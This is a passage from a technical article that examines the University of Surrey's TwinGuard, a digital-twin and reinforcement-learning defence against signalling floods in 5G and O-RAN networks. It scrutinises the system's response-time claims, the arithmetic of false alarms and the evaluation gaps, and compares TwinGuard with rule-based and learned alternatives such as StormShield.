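A twin also makes it possible to calculate the reward. The trainers launched the attack themselves, so they know which requests were fake and can penalise the agent for every genuine one it blocks. On a live network, a blocked phone disappears from the measurements, and it may take hours to find out whether its owner was an attacker.

However, it is hard to use the same copy for training and for tracking the live network. As soon as the trainers flood the twin, it no longer matches the real network, which is not under attack. They need a second copy that starts from the same state and then runs separately. Surrey's announcement describes a single live replica and does not specify whether the training used a separate one.

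Training an agent directly in a twin would also be slow. In Hammar's twins, which run the same software as the real system, one attack or countermeasure can take several minutes. At 3 minutes each, 5,000 actions would take more than 10 days. Hammar therefore uses measurements from the twin to build a much simpler mathematical model and trains the agent in that model, where an action takes milliseconds. At 5 milliseconds each, 5,000 actions take 25 seconds. Hammar then tests the agent in the twin. If it does well, the operator can deploy it. If not, Hammar collects more data and repeats the training.

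According to Shojafar, TwinGuard's AI learns directly from the virtual copy, which suggests it skips the simpler model. This may be feasible because the twin updates every few milliseconds, but updating a set of measurements is much less work than running a complete attack. The announcement doesn't give a training time.

*AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (2025) reviewed 22 studies that trained or tested AI in digital twins. In 19 of them, the twin received live data from a physical system and controlled it. But *Towards Resilient and Autonomous Networks* (2026) lists a network twin that can train agents and test their actions among the components that do not yet exist in deployable form. *Toward Trustworthy Digital Twins in AI Agent-based Wireless Network Optimization* (2025) warns that agents trained in an unreliable twin may perform much worse on the real network.

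### What "proactive" can mean

Gupta and colleagues call TwinGuard "proactive" in the title of their paper. In the announcement, Gupta says the agent can "anticipate and stop" attacks, Shojafar says it can spot trouble "before any impact", and Sotiris Moschoyiannis says networks can learn to recognise attackers' behaviour "as they unfold". Of these three descriptions, only Gupta's could mean predicting an attack that has not begun.

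Such a prediction would need advance evidence. An attacker's decision to strike leaves no trace in the telemetry, but the preparations might. A fake base station has to start transmitting before phones can report it, so a cell that is missing from the operator's own list could be a warning. A newly installed xApp might send a few unusual requests as a trial. Ordinary overloads are easier to foresee than attacks because some come from planned events, such as football matches. The agent in *From Reactive to Agentic Resilience* (2026), a defence against signalling storms, can use a calendar of such events and a short forecast of incoming requests.

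Moschoyiannis's description fits early recognition better, and this can still happen before users notice anything. In a signalling storm, new requests and repeated attempts increase immediately, while the queue grows only afterwards. *From Reactive to Agentic Resilience* therefore bases the agent's judgement on the requests and repeated attempts. In the earlier queue example, the attack immediately raised the number of requests from 400 to 1,300 a second, but after a tenth of a second the waiting requests filled only 1% of the controller's buffer, so an agent watching the queue would have seen almost no sign of the attack.

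A twin could also predict the consequences of an attack that has already started. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a network twin as a calibrated simulator that predicts the results of different actions. In the queue example, a twin running ahead of real time could calculate that the buffer would fill in about 10 seconds and compare that with the result of a block. This would forecast the damage rather than the attack. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* uses "proactive" in a similar sense, for early warnings that let an operator act before equipment fails.

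Based on the published description, TwinGuard most plausibly recognises attacks soon after they start. The two attacks in Surrey's tests were floods, which the system detected and blocked. The announcement includes no case in which it raised an alarm before the first fake signal or excessive request.

The earlier an agent tries to recognise a flood, the less certain its evidence is. In the queue example, the controller receives an average of 4 requests in 10 milliseconds normally and 13 during the attack. If genuine requests arrive independently of each other, chance alone will produce 13 or more about once every 37 seconds, and an agent that blocked traffic on this evidence would interrupt honest users each time. Waiting for 100 milliseconds makes the decision much safer in this simple case, because the averages are then 40 and 130, and chance will practically never produce a difference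 that large. However, genuine bursts on a real network can last much longer than a tenth of a second.

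## What did the tests show, and what does "under a tenth of a second" measure?

The University of Surrey gives only two results in its announcement, both of them times. TwinGuard detected and blocked attacks in under 100 milliseconds in both test environments, and Neha Gupta cites a time of under 10 milliseconds in O-RAN networks. Surrey doesn't give a detection rate or a false-positive rate, or say how often the team ran each attack or how busy the networks were. Press releases often omit such figures, so the team may have measured them and could have reported some in the six-page paper by Gupta and colleagues.

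### The two test networks

The first environment was a simulated O-RAN with several cells. A simulator calculates how masts and phones would behave, without radio signals and usually without the software an operator would run. Simulation lets researchers choose the number of phones, repeat the same attack many times and change one condition at a time. However, simulated equipment fails only in ways its programmers have modelled, so a simulated base station with unlimited capacity would survive any flood.

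The second environment ran working network software, OpenAirInterface and FlexRIC, without physical masts. Such software has real bugs, and a simulator would probably not have included the internal check that made FlexRIC crash in experiments by Klement and colleagues. Blocking E2 subscription flooding in the second environment is therefore better evidence than blocking it in the first.

Surrey calls the second environment a "5G core network", although its use of FlexRIC implies that it also had virtual base stations. The label could mislead readers into thinking TwinGuard protects the core. Both attacks that Surrey names hit the radio access network or its controller, so the tests don't show whether TwinGuard can stop attacks on the core's own functions, such as registration.

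It is also unclear which attack the team ran in which environment. Handover flooding needs at least two cells, so the simulated network would suit it. E2 subscription flooding needs a controller with xApps, which FlexRIC provides. If the team divided the attacks this way, it tested each in only one environment.

The test networks were probably small, because the team plans to expand next to larger, multi-cell environments. O-RAN base stations report on each phone separately, so the twin has more data to process as the number of phones grows. Suppose it needs 10 microseconds to process each report. A test network with 5 cells and 20 phones in each would produce 100 reports at a time, which would take 1 millisecond. An operator's controller might oversee 500 cells with 200 phones in each, and those 100,000 reports would keep a single processor busy for a second. The operator could spread the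 work over many processors or collect fewer measurements, but a time measured on the small network might not apply to the larger one.

### When the clock starts and stops

A response time is the gap between two events, and Surrey does not define either of them in its announcement.

Response time to a sudden flood is naturally measured from the first malicious message, but for an attack that builds up slowly, the choice of starting point makes a large difference. An xApp that sends 10 subscription requests a second would need 10 seconds to exceed 100, the most that Klement and colleagues expect from a normal xApp. If a defence blocks the xApp 50 milliseconds later, its response time is either 50 milliseconds or about 10 seconds, depending on whether the clock starts at the request that exceeded 100 or at the first one. Surrey mentions slow escalation as a way attackers hide, but both attacks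 it names are floods.

The measurement could also end when the agent decides to block, when the controller sends the command, or when the base station stops processing the attacker's messages, which is the only one of these events that relieves the network.

A simulator also usually has its own clock. It can pause the simulated network while the agent calculates, so a decision that takes 40 milliseconds on a real computer takes no simulated time. A time measured in the first environment could therefore be shorter than the defence would need in reality. The second environment is less likely to have this problem if its software ran at normal speed, as mobile network software generally does.

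"Under 100 milliseconds" could also be an average or a maximum. Suppose a defence takes 40 milliseconds in 99 tests and 3 seconds in one. Its average is about 70 milliseconds, but in the slow test, a base station that fills up in a third of a second would have failed before the defence acted.

The number of tests matters for the same reason. A defence that passes all 10 of its tests could still have a true failure rate as high as 26% (at the usual 95% confidence level). After 100 tests without a failure, the upper limit falls to about 3%, and after 300 to about 1%. These figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble the attacks the defence will later face.

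### Five delays

Some uses of a twin don't need speed. For example, 3GPP has studied how operators could reproduce a flood of control messages in a twin and test countermeasures before changing anything on the real network (Liu, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026, *Tutorial on Closed-Loop and Application-Aware Digital Twins for Future Wireless Networks*). Such a study could take an afternoon, but TwinGuard has to work while the attack is under way, so every step of its loop adds delay.

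Liu and colleagues divide a digital twin's work into six repeating stages: measuring the network, preparing the data, updating the twin, making predictions, evaluating possible decisions and carrying out the chosen action. In a defence against flooding attacks, these stages cause five main delays. The times below are invented because Surrey's announcement doesn't break the time down.

| Step | Assumed delay |
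|---|---|
| Waiting for the next report from the network | Depends on the reporting interval |
| Updating the twin | 5 milliseconds |
| Choosing an action | 2 milliseconds |
| Sending the command | 5 milliseconds |
| Carrying out the block | 8 milliseconds |

The last four steps add up to 20 milliseconds, but the defence can still miss its limit of 100 milliseconds. If the base stations report every 100 milliseconds and an attack starts just after a report, the limit has already passed when the next report gives the twin its first sign of the attack.

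On average, an attack that starts at a random moment has to wait half an interval for the next report. This gives the following response times:

| Reporting interval | Average response | Slowest response | Blocked within 100 milliseconds | Blocked within 100 milliseconds if the agent needs two reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 25 milliseconds | 30 milliseconds | All | All |
| 50 milliseconds | 45 milliseconds | 70 milliseconds | All | 60% |
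| 100 milliseconds | 70 milliseconds | 120 milliseconds | 80% | None |
| 1 second | 520 milliseconds | 1,020 milliseconds | 8% | None |

The last column matters because the first report may cover only a short part of the attack. If reports come every 100 milliseconds and a flood like the one in the earlier queue example begins halfway through an interval, the count in the first report would rise from about 40 requests to 85. The next report would contain the full 130, and a cautious agent might well wait for it.

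A faster model would barely help with the longer reporting intervals. If the agent chose its action instantly, the average response with a 100-millisecond interval would fall from 70 to 68 milliseconds. Halving that interval would save 25 milliseconds, but the network would have to send twice as many reports and the twin would have to process them.

Standard ways of supplying a twin with data may be much too slow for a defence like TwinGuard. Liu and colleagues describe an ITU recommendation on twins of 5G networks, Y.3092, which suggests that networks support data collection at adjustable intervals, from seconds to minutes. It also allows continuous streams of data, and such a defence would need something like that.

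Surrey describes TwinGuard's twin as updating every few milliseconds. If new measurements arrive that often, the waiting time is very short and a total of under 100 milliseconds is plausible. But the phrase could also mean that the twin recalculates its state every few milliseconds from older data. Liu and colleagues distinguish the twinning rate, which is how often updates arrive from the physical network, from the age of the twin, which is the time since the last update. A twin that recalculates every 5 milliseconds but receives measurements every 100 milliseconds can still be almost 100 milliseconds out of date.

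Some twins fill such gaps with predictions. Liu and colleagues recommend this to reduce the number of updates, using a neural network that learns how traffic usually develops and helps decide when the base stations need to send new data. This could save a lot of capacity on an ordinary day, but it is risky for a security system because a prediction based on normal traffic will continue to show normal traffic during the first moments of an attack.

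A defence doesn't have to wait for the reporting interval to end if it counts events as they happen. Subscription requests from xApps pass through the controller, so software there could count them immediately. Handovers occur between base stations, which would have to notify the controller of each one or send frequent summaries. TwinGuard might therefore respond faster to E2 subscription flooding than to handover flooding, but Surrey does not give separate times for the two attacks.

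The flood can also delay the response to it. In the queue example, a new request waits about 30 milliseconds after a tenth of a second of flooding, and so would a blocking command that joined the same queue. The controller could avoid this delay by giving blocking commands priority. The team would also need to measure the agent's calculation time during an attack, because a processor busy with thousands of requests may take longer to compute a decision than an idle one.

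Distance would add a little more delay on an operator's network. Light travels through optical fibre at roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a controller 100 kilometres from a base station adds about 1 millisecond per round trip. That matters little when the limit is 100 milliseconds, but it takes up a tenth of a 10-millisecond limit.

### Ten milliseconds or a hundred?

Surrey's two figures are consistent, since a response that takes less than 10 milliseconds also takes less than 100. But they may measure different things, because it would be odd for a press office to put the slower figure in its headline if the faster one described the same thing.

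Gupta may be referring to a different part of the loop. An agent can often choose an action within a few milliseconds, but the complete response takes several times longer. In the illustrative budget above, updating the twin and choosing an action together take 7 milliseconds, while the complete response averages 45 milliseconds with a 50-millisecond reporting interval. A developer could quote the first figure and a press office the second, and both would be accurate.

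The figures might also come from different environments. Gupta refers to "O-RAN networks", and Surrey's description of the tests uses the term O-RAN only for the simulated environment. TwinGuard may have taken under 10 milliseconds there and somewhat longer in the virtual network, with 100 milliseconds as a limit that covers both. Or 10 milliseconds could be a typical time and 100 the slowest.

The 10-millisecond figure is less likely to cover the complete response on a working network, because the O-RAN Alliance designed the near-real-time controller for slower loops. With a reporting interval of 4 milliseconds, the other four steps would have to average less than 1.5 milliseconds each. But Gupta says the agent can "anticipate and stop" attacks in this time, which sounds like the whole process. It is unclear from the announcement which is correct, so 100 milliseconds is the safer figure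 for judging the system.

Which figure is right makes little difference for the attacks in the earlier experiments. Even the base station that Giustini and colleagues filled took about a third of a second, so a block after 100 milliseconds would leave more than 200 milliseconds to spare. The faster time would matter mainly for an attack that exhausts a resource within a few dozen milliseconds, and the experiments described so far do not include one.

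### How often would it be wrong?

A defence that decides quickly usually decides often, which gives it more chances to make mistakes. Its response time doesn't measure how many it makes.

An agent that decided every 10 milliseconds whether the current traffic was an attack would make 8.64 million decisions a day. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would make 8,640 wrong decisions a day, or one every 10 seconds. An agent with the same error rate that decided once a second would make about 86 a day. These numbers are illustrative, as Surrey has not announced TwinGuard's error rate or how often it decides.

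Most of these mistakes would be false positives, because attacks are rare. Suppose the network has one 10-second attack a day, covering 1,000 decisions. The agent recognises the attack in 99% of those decisions and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of the decisions it makes when there is no attack.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| During the attack | 990 | 10 |
| During normal traffic | 8,639 | 8,630,361 |

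Only about one alarm in ten is real, although the agent is right in 99.9% of its decisions. An agent that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.99% of them but useless. To judge TwinGuard, readers would therefore need the number of false alarms as well as an accuracy figure. If the attack came once a month instead of once a day, fewer than 1 alarm in 200 would be real.

The simplest remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If mistakes were independent, three consecutive false alarms would occur about once in 116 days. Waiting for three alarms would add 20 milliseconds to the response, which would fit within a limit of 100 milliseconds but not one of 10.

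These mistakes are rarely independent, because decisions 10 milliseconds apart rely on nearly the same measurements. If a full train looks like an attack at one moment, it will still look like one at the next. The 8,640 wrong decisions might therefore form about 86 episodes of one second each. Waiting for three alarms would hardly shorten an episode, and every handover the agent blocked during it could cut off a passenger's call.

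How much harm a mistake does depends on the countermeasure. Thousands of mistakes a day might go unnoticed if the agent makes a phone wait 10 milliseconds before a handover, but even one could be unacceptable if the agent removes an xApp that balances traffic across a city.

### What a full test would report

In their tutorial, Liu and colleagues list five things researchers need to validate a defence that uses a digital twin. They wrote the list for traffic floods against a core network, but all five apply equally well to floods of handovers or subscriptions.

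| Requirement | What Surrey has announced |
|---|---|
| Labelled attacks, so that researchers know which traffic was malicious | Two named types of attack |
| An explicit countermeasure | Blocking, without details |
| Counts of detections and false alarms | None |
| Time to enforcement | Under 100 milliseconds to detect and block, without defined start and end points |
| Loss of honest traffic | None |

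Labelling the messages was probably the easiest requirement for the Surrey team to meet, because researchers who launch an attack themselves know which messages belong to it. A record of those messages would also let them count detections and false alarms with little extra work.

The countermeasure needs a fuller description because "blocked" could mean very different actions. In a handover flood, the system could ignore one false cell, disconnect the phones that reported it or stop all handovers in the area. All three would end the flood, but the last would also cut off passengers on a train passing through.

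The loss of honest traffic is therefore the most serious gap. A defence that refused every handover would respond very quickly, so speed alone can't show whether a defence blocks only attackers or genuine users too. The test should include genuine users who move between cells during the attack. The researchers could then compare how many of these users' handovers fail without an attack, during an attack with no defence, and during an attack with the defence on. If, for example, 1% failed normally, 60% during an undefended attack and 3% with the defence on, the defence would clearly be worth having, but if 50% still failed with it on, its speed would have achieved very little.

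Normal traffic in the test also has to vary. Liu and colleagues discuss a simple detector that raises an alarm when traffic departs too far from its average, and they insist that researchers test it on legitimate traffic whose level changes over time. Almost any detector would look good on a network of 20 phones that behave identically all day. A fairer test would include a rush hour, a train that crosses several cells and a base station that restarts after an update.

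Liu and colleagues are similarly strict about their own example, in which a twin monitors and predicts a radio network's energy use. They don't infer any energy savings from the example's chart because it shows neither an action the system took nor a baseline for comparison. TwinGuard's result is stronger, since Surrey reports that the system acted and the attacks stopped. But the announcement gives no baseline either, although Surrey meant the tests to find out whether TwinGuard could respond faster than traditional security systems.

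The ITU's five-level scale for network twins, which runs from a one-way picture of the network to full autonomy, does not fill these gaps. Liu and colleagues place near-real-time AI optimisation of a radio access network at level four, and TwinGuard would probably belong there too, judging by its description. But a defence could reach that level and still block far too many legitimate users.

Surrey's results make it credible that a twin and a learning agent can complete the loop fast enough to stop a flood in a small laboratory network. They are not enough to estimate how many attacks TwinGuard would miss or how many customers it would disconnect.

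The second of these would be fairly easy to investigate. The team could run TwinGuard on the virtual network without any attack, with traffic that rises and falls as it does on a real network, and count how often it blocks something. If it ran for three days without a false alarm, the team could conclude with 95% confidence that false alarms average no more than about one a day under those conditions.

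## Do learned defences beat simpler rules?

Mohammad Shojafar, one of TwinGuard's developers, thinks learned defences beat simpler rules. In the University of Surrey's announcement, he says that attacks on today's 5G networks are too fast and too complex for security systems with fixed rules. A rule is rarely too slow, because a computer can compare a count with a limit in well under a millisecond. The harder task is writing a rule that separates an attack from normal traffic on a busy evening, and how hard that is depends on the attack.

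### Four ways to stop a flood

A signature-based defence compares incoming messages with descriptions of known attacks, called signatures, and rejects any that match. This works against a message with a recognisable defect, such as the specially constructed request that exploits the flaw in the J release of the O-RAN Software Community's controller. It does little against floods of fake handover reports or surplus subscription requests, because each message looks valid on its own. *Interpretable Anomaly-Based DDoS Detection in AI-RAN with XAI and LLMs* (Chatzimiltis, Shojafar and colleagues, 2025) adds that signatures fail against new attacks, which led researchers towards systems that learn normal behaviour.

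A rate limit restricts how many requests one source can make. In a common version, each source has tokens and uses one per request. If it starts with b tokens and gains r per second, it can make at most b + rt requests in t seconds. Suppose the controller in the earlier queue example gives each xApp 100 tokens and one more every second. The malicious xApp sends 900 requests a second, so it runs out after 0.11 seconds. About 33 requests are waiting by then, and the controller clears them in less than a tenth of a second. This rule would stop the flood about as quickly as TwinGuard did in Surrey's tests, provided that refusing a request takes the controller almost no processing time.

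Handover flooding is harder to limit because the requests can come from many phones. Suppose each phone may trigger one handover every 5 seconds. Ten attacker-controlled phones could then trigger only 2 a second. But if a fake base station causes 1,000 ordinary phones to report a false cell, they could trigger 200 a second without any phone exceeding the limit. A limit for the whole area would stop this, but it would also block legitimate handovers when a full train passes through.

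Access control sets out who may do what. An operator can refuse to install an unknown xApp, or allow one to read measurements but not send commands. For handovers, the operator could keep a list of genuine neighbouring cells and have base stations ignore reports about any others. That would defeat a fake cell with an invented identity, but not one that copies the identity of a real neighbour.

Learned detection sets its alarm limits from data. The simplest form records the usual number of requests and raises an alarm when the number is unusually high. A more complex model combines many measurements, so it could treat a burst of handovers as suspicious because few of the phones arrive in their new cell. Combining measurements might help a lot against handover flooding, but it helps less against E2 subscription flooding, where the number of requests is enough to expose the attack.

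### Would the O-RAN security requirements be enough?

The O-RAN Alliance and 3GPP already require some protection. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (Katsis, Karim and Bertino, 2025) lists basics such as secure transport, which encrypts messages; mutual authentication, in which components prove their identities to each other; and integrity checks, which detect altered messages. The near-real-time controller's design also includes a security subsystem. Its main task is to prevent malicious xApps from harming the network's performance or leaking data, according to *An Open-RAN Testbed for Detecting and Mitigating Radio-Access Anomalies* (Bogucka, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025).

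An operator that enforced the basics would keep out programs posing as approved xApps and intruders who altered messages on the E2 interface. It would not keep out the attackers that Klement and colleagues describe, because an xApp that has been hijacked, or that comes from a dishonest developer or a competitor, can have valid credentials, and its subscription requests arrive encrypted and unaltered.

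Permissions would help only if they were specific. If an xApp has permission to subscribe and no maximum is set, it can subscribe 10,000 times without breaking a rule. Katsis and colleagues find that current guidance does not define precisely enough what xApps may do, and they see another gap in how operators buy and install xApps. They propose zero trust, in which every component gets only the access it needs and has to keep proving that it should have it.

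For this attack, the most important addition would be a limit on the number of subscriptions per xApp. Such a limit kept FlexRIC running in Klement and colleagues' tests, without any learning. It also works against slow escalation, because an xApp limited to 100 open subscriptions can't get any more, however slowly it reaches 100.

The operator would have to base each xApp's maximum on the number of base stations, since an xApp that balances traffic across 500 of them needs at least 500 subscriptions. Several malicious xApps could also split the subscriptions between them. If the maximum were 100, twenty xApps with 90 each would stay within it and still hold 1,800 in total. A maximum for all xApps together would protect the controller but might leave no subscriptions for the honest ones. A model that compares the xApps' behaviour might do better.

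Such limits do not repair faulty software. A single specially crafted request can exploit the flaw in the J release, and Giustini and colleagues attribute attacks on the subscription system to poor message checking as well as weak access control. The basic requirements would therefore not prevent E2 subscription flooding, but adding a maximum and installing software updates would probably stop the versions researchers have demonstrated.

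### StormShield

A maximum per source is no use against a signalling storm, because the attacking device never proves its identity and uses a new temporary one for each attempt. For this attack, the O-RAN Alliance's own use-case report calls for detection in the near-real-time controller and countermeasures over the E2 interface. Giustini and colleagues followed that plan when they built StormShield, an xApp that works in four steps:

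1. It counts the requests to connect, the base station's replies and the completed connections in a moving window of 100 milliseconds.
2. If there are more than three requests and fewer than a quarter of them lead to a connection, it suspects an attack. If there are many requests and most succeed, it treats the network as busy.
3. It groups recent requests by signal strength and timing advance, a correction for the signal's travel time that gives a rough idea of the device's distance. A large, dense group suggests that one device is sending most of the requests.
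4. The base station rejects new requests that resemble that group. The block expires if no more of them arrive, and lasts longer if the attacker persists.

StormShield is much closer to the rule-based systems that Shojafar criticises than to TwinGuard. It has no training phase, and its designers chose most of its thresholds by hand, although many textbooks count its grouping method, DBSCAN, as machine learning.

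The tests used real radio signals indoors. One base station was a software-defined radio, and the other used a commercial Foxconn radio unit. Both ran OpenAirInterface software and connected to FlexRIC, the controller in Surrey's second test environment. The legitimate device was a OnePlus smartphone, and the attacks came from software-defined radios, one of which the team pushed on a cart. Each scenario had 12 runs with an attack and 12 without.

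| Scenario | Attacks stopped | False alarms without an attack | Honest phone blocked during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker, software-defined radio | 12 of 12 | 0 | 3 of 12 |
| Two attackers, software-defined radio | 11 of 12 | 0 | 2 of 12 |
| One attacker, Foxconn unit | 12 of 12 | 0 | 2 of 12 |
| Two attackers, Foxconn unit | 11 of 12 | 0 | 2 of 12 |
| One moving attacker, Foxconn unit | 11 of 12 | 0 | 3 of 12 |

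Giustini and colleagues report an average accuracy of 97.6% across runs with and without an attack. StormShield detected and blocked a single attacker in 91 milliseconds on average and two attackers in 122, well under the 300 milliseconds or more that the undefended base station took to fill up. Extra capacity alone was a poor substitute for blocking attackers, because the time to fill the base station grew only in proportion to the number of connections it allowed. Four times the capacity would have gained about a second.

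StormShield blocked an honest user's smartphone in 12 of the 60 attacks, or one in five. In further tests, the team carried the phone to five places while two attackers were active. It connected at the first attempt 80% of the time on average, and 60% of the time in the worst place. This is still far better than no defence, since a full base station would have turned away every new phone.

StormShield makes these mistakes because it recognises devices by their radio signal. In a building, timing advance hardly helped to tell the phone from the attacker. The attacker's value was 32, and the phone's average at eight positions was between 30.9 and 31.2, which is within or close to the permitted difference of 1. StormShield therefore relied mainly on signal strength, and a phone whose signal was about as strong as the attacker's could be blocked. Giustini and colleagues expect timing to separate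 devices better outdoors.

Their experiments with other settings support part of Shojafar's criticism:

| Setting | Attacks stopped | False alarms | Honest phone blocked during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen settings | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Narrower range of signal strength | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Wider range of signal strength | 86% | 0% | 71% |
| Lower threshold for requests | 100% | 14% | 0% |
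| Higher threshold for requests | 29% | 0% | Not measurable |

A poorly chosen threshold could make the defence nearly useless. The attacker sent fewer than five requests per window on average, so a threshold of ten missed most attacks. An operator would probably have to adjust such values for every site. The percentages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests only about seven runs per setting. The small number of runs may be why the chosen settings never blocked the honest phone in these tests but blocked it in a fifth of the later attacks.

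There were no false alarms in 60 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 5% per run (at 95% confidence). More importantly, the tests included only one honest phone, and Giustini and colleagues leave larger numbers of users to future work. StormShield's rule for recognising a busy network is sensible, but it has not yet been tested with many honest users.

### A slower storm

Bogucka and colleagues, at Poznan University of Technology and the company Rimedo Labs, tested a simpler detector that learns its limits. It is meant for networks of stationary devices, such as sensors. For each value of timing advance, an xApp spends an hour recording how many connection requests arrive per minute. It then gives each new count a score:

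score = (current count − average count) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the count usually varies. If the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, a count of 7 is two standard deviations above the average, so its score is 2. When the score exceeds a threshold, the base station rejects all requests with that timing value, including those from legitimate devices at the same distance.

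The testbed had two smartphones and one cell with real radio signals. One phone behaved like a sensor and asked to connect three times a minute. The other launched 15 small storms an hour, each with 12 requests sent 2 seconds apart. With a threshold of 1, the xApp detected about 68% of the storms and kept false alarms below 0.5%. Bogucka and colleagues consider this a good balance because a weak storm may do no harm, while a false alarm always disturbs someone.

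The low false-alarm rate probably depended on the phone's regular behaviour. If the number of requests followed a bell curve, about 16% of ordinary counts would score above 1. A real network would therefore need a higher threshold, and the xApp would then miss more storms. Even the single stationary phone's requests appeared under three timing values.

The team also tested a defence against jamming, in which an attacker transmits noise to disrupt the radio link. This xApp measures the share of recent data blocks that failed to arrive and compares it with a threshold. It detected more than half of the jamming when it averaged over 10,000 blocks. Shorter averages were faster but made detection less likely at the same rate of false alarms.

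To counter jamming, the base station switches the affected phone to a slower, more robust way of transmitting, rather than blocking any device. Without jamming, 95% of test messages made the round trip in under 40 milliseconds. Intermittent jamming raised that limit to 199 milliseconds, and the defence brought it down to 56. The slower transmission takes up more of the cell's capacity, so the cell can serve fewer devices at once, but a false alarm would still leave the phone connected.

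### What the learned systems add

Shojafar also worked on two of the more elaborate learned systems. The first, by Chatzimiltis and colleagues at Surrey, detects floods of users' data, in which infected phones send large amounts of useless traffic. It is an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, and reads 14 measurements per phone, including data rates and transmission errors, at three consecutive moments.

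The data came from a 5G test network at the Greek research centre Demokritos, with three cells and nine devices, up to five of them malicious. They comprise 686,009 samples, of which 1.7% belong to attacks. The other figures in the comparison come from earlier work on the same data:

| Method | Attack samples missed | Normal samples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM by Chatzimiltis and colleagues | 6.31% | 0.05% |
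| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 2.54% | 0.16% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.15% | 0.02% |

K-nearest neighbours, the simplest of these methods, made the fewest mistakes of both kinds. It has no neural network. It finds the ten stored examples most similar to a new sample and uses their most common label. Chatzimiltis and colleagues object that it is slow to run and ignores how traffic develops over time. Slowness matters little for nine devices that report every 5 seconds, but it matters more for an operator whose 100,000 phones would send 20,000 samples a second. At that scale, even the LSTM's low false-alarm rate would produce about 10 false alarms a second.

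All three methods learn from data, so the comparison shows only that a more complicated model is not necessarily a better one. It may also overstate how well k-nearest neighbours performs. Samples taken 5 seconds apart during the same attack are very similar, so if some were used for training and others for testing, the method only had to match each test sample to a near copy in the training data.

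The LSTM takes 0.03 milliseconds to classify a sample on an ordinary processor, but the network supplies new data only every 5 seconds, and the model needs three samples in a row. A base station like the one in the StormShield tests would fill up long before the second sample arrived.

Training a learned defence on new attacks can also make it worse at detecting old ones. Chatzimiltis and colleagues trained the LSTM on one day's data after another, then tested it on the earlier days. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it found with the share of its alarms that were real and has a maximum of 1. The score fell to between 0.36 and 0.70 when the new training data contained no old examples, but stayed at 0.96 or higher when it contained a modest share of them. Adding a rule to a list leaves the existing rules in place, but an operator would have to test a learned defence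 against old attacks after every update.

Unusually, the system also explains its alarms, which is its most distinctive feature. Two standard techniques, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each measurement contributed to a decision, and a large language model uses the results to advise the operator, for example to limit a phone's upload speed. This part runs on the slower controller because language models can take too long for the near-real-time one. The team scored the explanations for readability, which does not measure whether they were correct. People must do any blocking themselves, although the team plans to automate it.

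The second system, FedLLMGuard, uses a language model for the detection itself. Finextra (2025) reported in October that a PhD student working with the University of Portsmouth's Artificial Intelligence and Data Centre had created it. Rezaei, Taheri and Shojafar (2025) describe the system in *FedLLMGuard*, published in the journal Computer Networks. It trains across many devices without collecting their raw data in one place, a method called federated learning. Gaur reports in *AI-Driven Cyber Defense Framework* that it detected attacks with 98.64% accuracy, responded in 11.3 milliseconds and outperformed existing systems.

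Gaur doesn't give the false-positive rate or the share of attacks in the test data, so those results are hard to interpret. In the Demokritos data, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 98.3% of the time, so 98.64% could be excellent or nearly worthless. The 11.3 milliseconds might also cover only the model's calculation, not collecting data or blocking the attacker.

Ertürk, Duran and colleagues (2025), in *A Digital Twin Platform for QoS Optimization Under DoS Attacks*, also use a digital twin, but they try to keep emergency communications working while one device floods the network with data, rather than look for the attacker. A model in the twin predicts the delay under different settings, and a search program varies the length of the phones' transmission slots to find a combination with less delay.

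In a simulation with 10 to 250 devices, more data packets arrived than with the default slots, and delays were shorter, especially with many devices. Ertürk and colleagues present these results in charts and compare them only with the default. A simple rule that gives emergency calls priority might have done as well. Like the countermeasure for jamming, this approach can't disconnect an honest user by mistake, but it leaves the attacker free to continue.

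### Why the results do not form a ranking

| Defence | Attack | Method | Test | Response time | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StormShield, Giustini and colleagues | Signalling storm | Thresholds and grouping | Real radio signals, one honest phone | 91 to 122 milliseconds | None in 60 runs without an attack; honest phone blocked in 12 of 60 attacks |
| Storm detector, Bogucka and colleagues | Slow signalling storm | Learned average and variation | Real radio signals, one honest phone | No figure | Below 0.5% |
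| Explainable detector, Chatzimiltis and colleagues | Floods of users' data | Neural network | Recorded data from nine devices | 0.03 milliseconds to calculate, with data every 5 seconds | 0.05% of normal samples |
| FedLLMGuard, Rezaei and colleagues | Attacks on 5G, types not specified in the news report | Language model with federated learning | No details in the news report | 11.3 milliseconds | No figure in the news report |
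| Service-quality twin, Ertürk and colleagues | Flood of users' data | Prediction and search in a twin | Simulation with up to 250 devices | No figure | Does not block users |
| TwinGuard, University of Surrey | Handover and E2 subscription flooding | Reinforcement learning in a twin | Simulated and virtual networks | Under 100 milliseconds | No figure announced |

The results of the two signalling-storm defences are hard to compare because the attacks they faced differed so much in speed. StormShield stopped 95% of attacks when the attacker sent about 46 requests a second. Bogucka and colleagues' xApp detected 68%, but its attacker sent one request every 2 seconds, a rate roughly 90 times lower. A slow storm is much harder to notice but does less damage. Either system might do worse in the other's test.

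The false-positive figures also use different units. StormShield's are per run, while Chatzimiltis and colleagues' are per sample, and a single phone produces more than 17,000 samples a day. Some response times cover only a calculation, while others include the time taken to complete a block. Of the systems in the table, only TwinGuard was tested against handover flooding or E2 subscription flooding.

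Shojafar's point about speed has little support. StormShield's thresholds stopped a real radio attack in about the time Surrey gives for TwinGuard. A fixed maximum protected FlexRIC from E2 subscription flooding, so for that attack TwinGuard would have to outperform a rule that an operator could write quickly.

His point about complexity is more plausible for handover flooding, where a simple limit can't tell a fake cell from a full train. But StormShield suggests that a base station might tell them apart by comparing the handovers it prepares with the phones that arrive, because most phones on a train complete their handovers and most phones misled by a fake cell don't. A learned defence would need to do better than that comparison to justify its extra complexity.

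## What happens when the digital twin differs from the real network?

TwinGuard's agent learns from a digital twin and reads the network's state from it, so errors in the twin can cause errors in the defence. An attacker could introduce such errors deliberately, but they can also arise when the network changes or measurements go missing. A limit on the number of subscriptions avoids this problem because it works without a model of the network.

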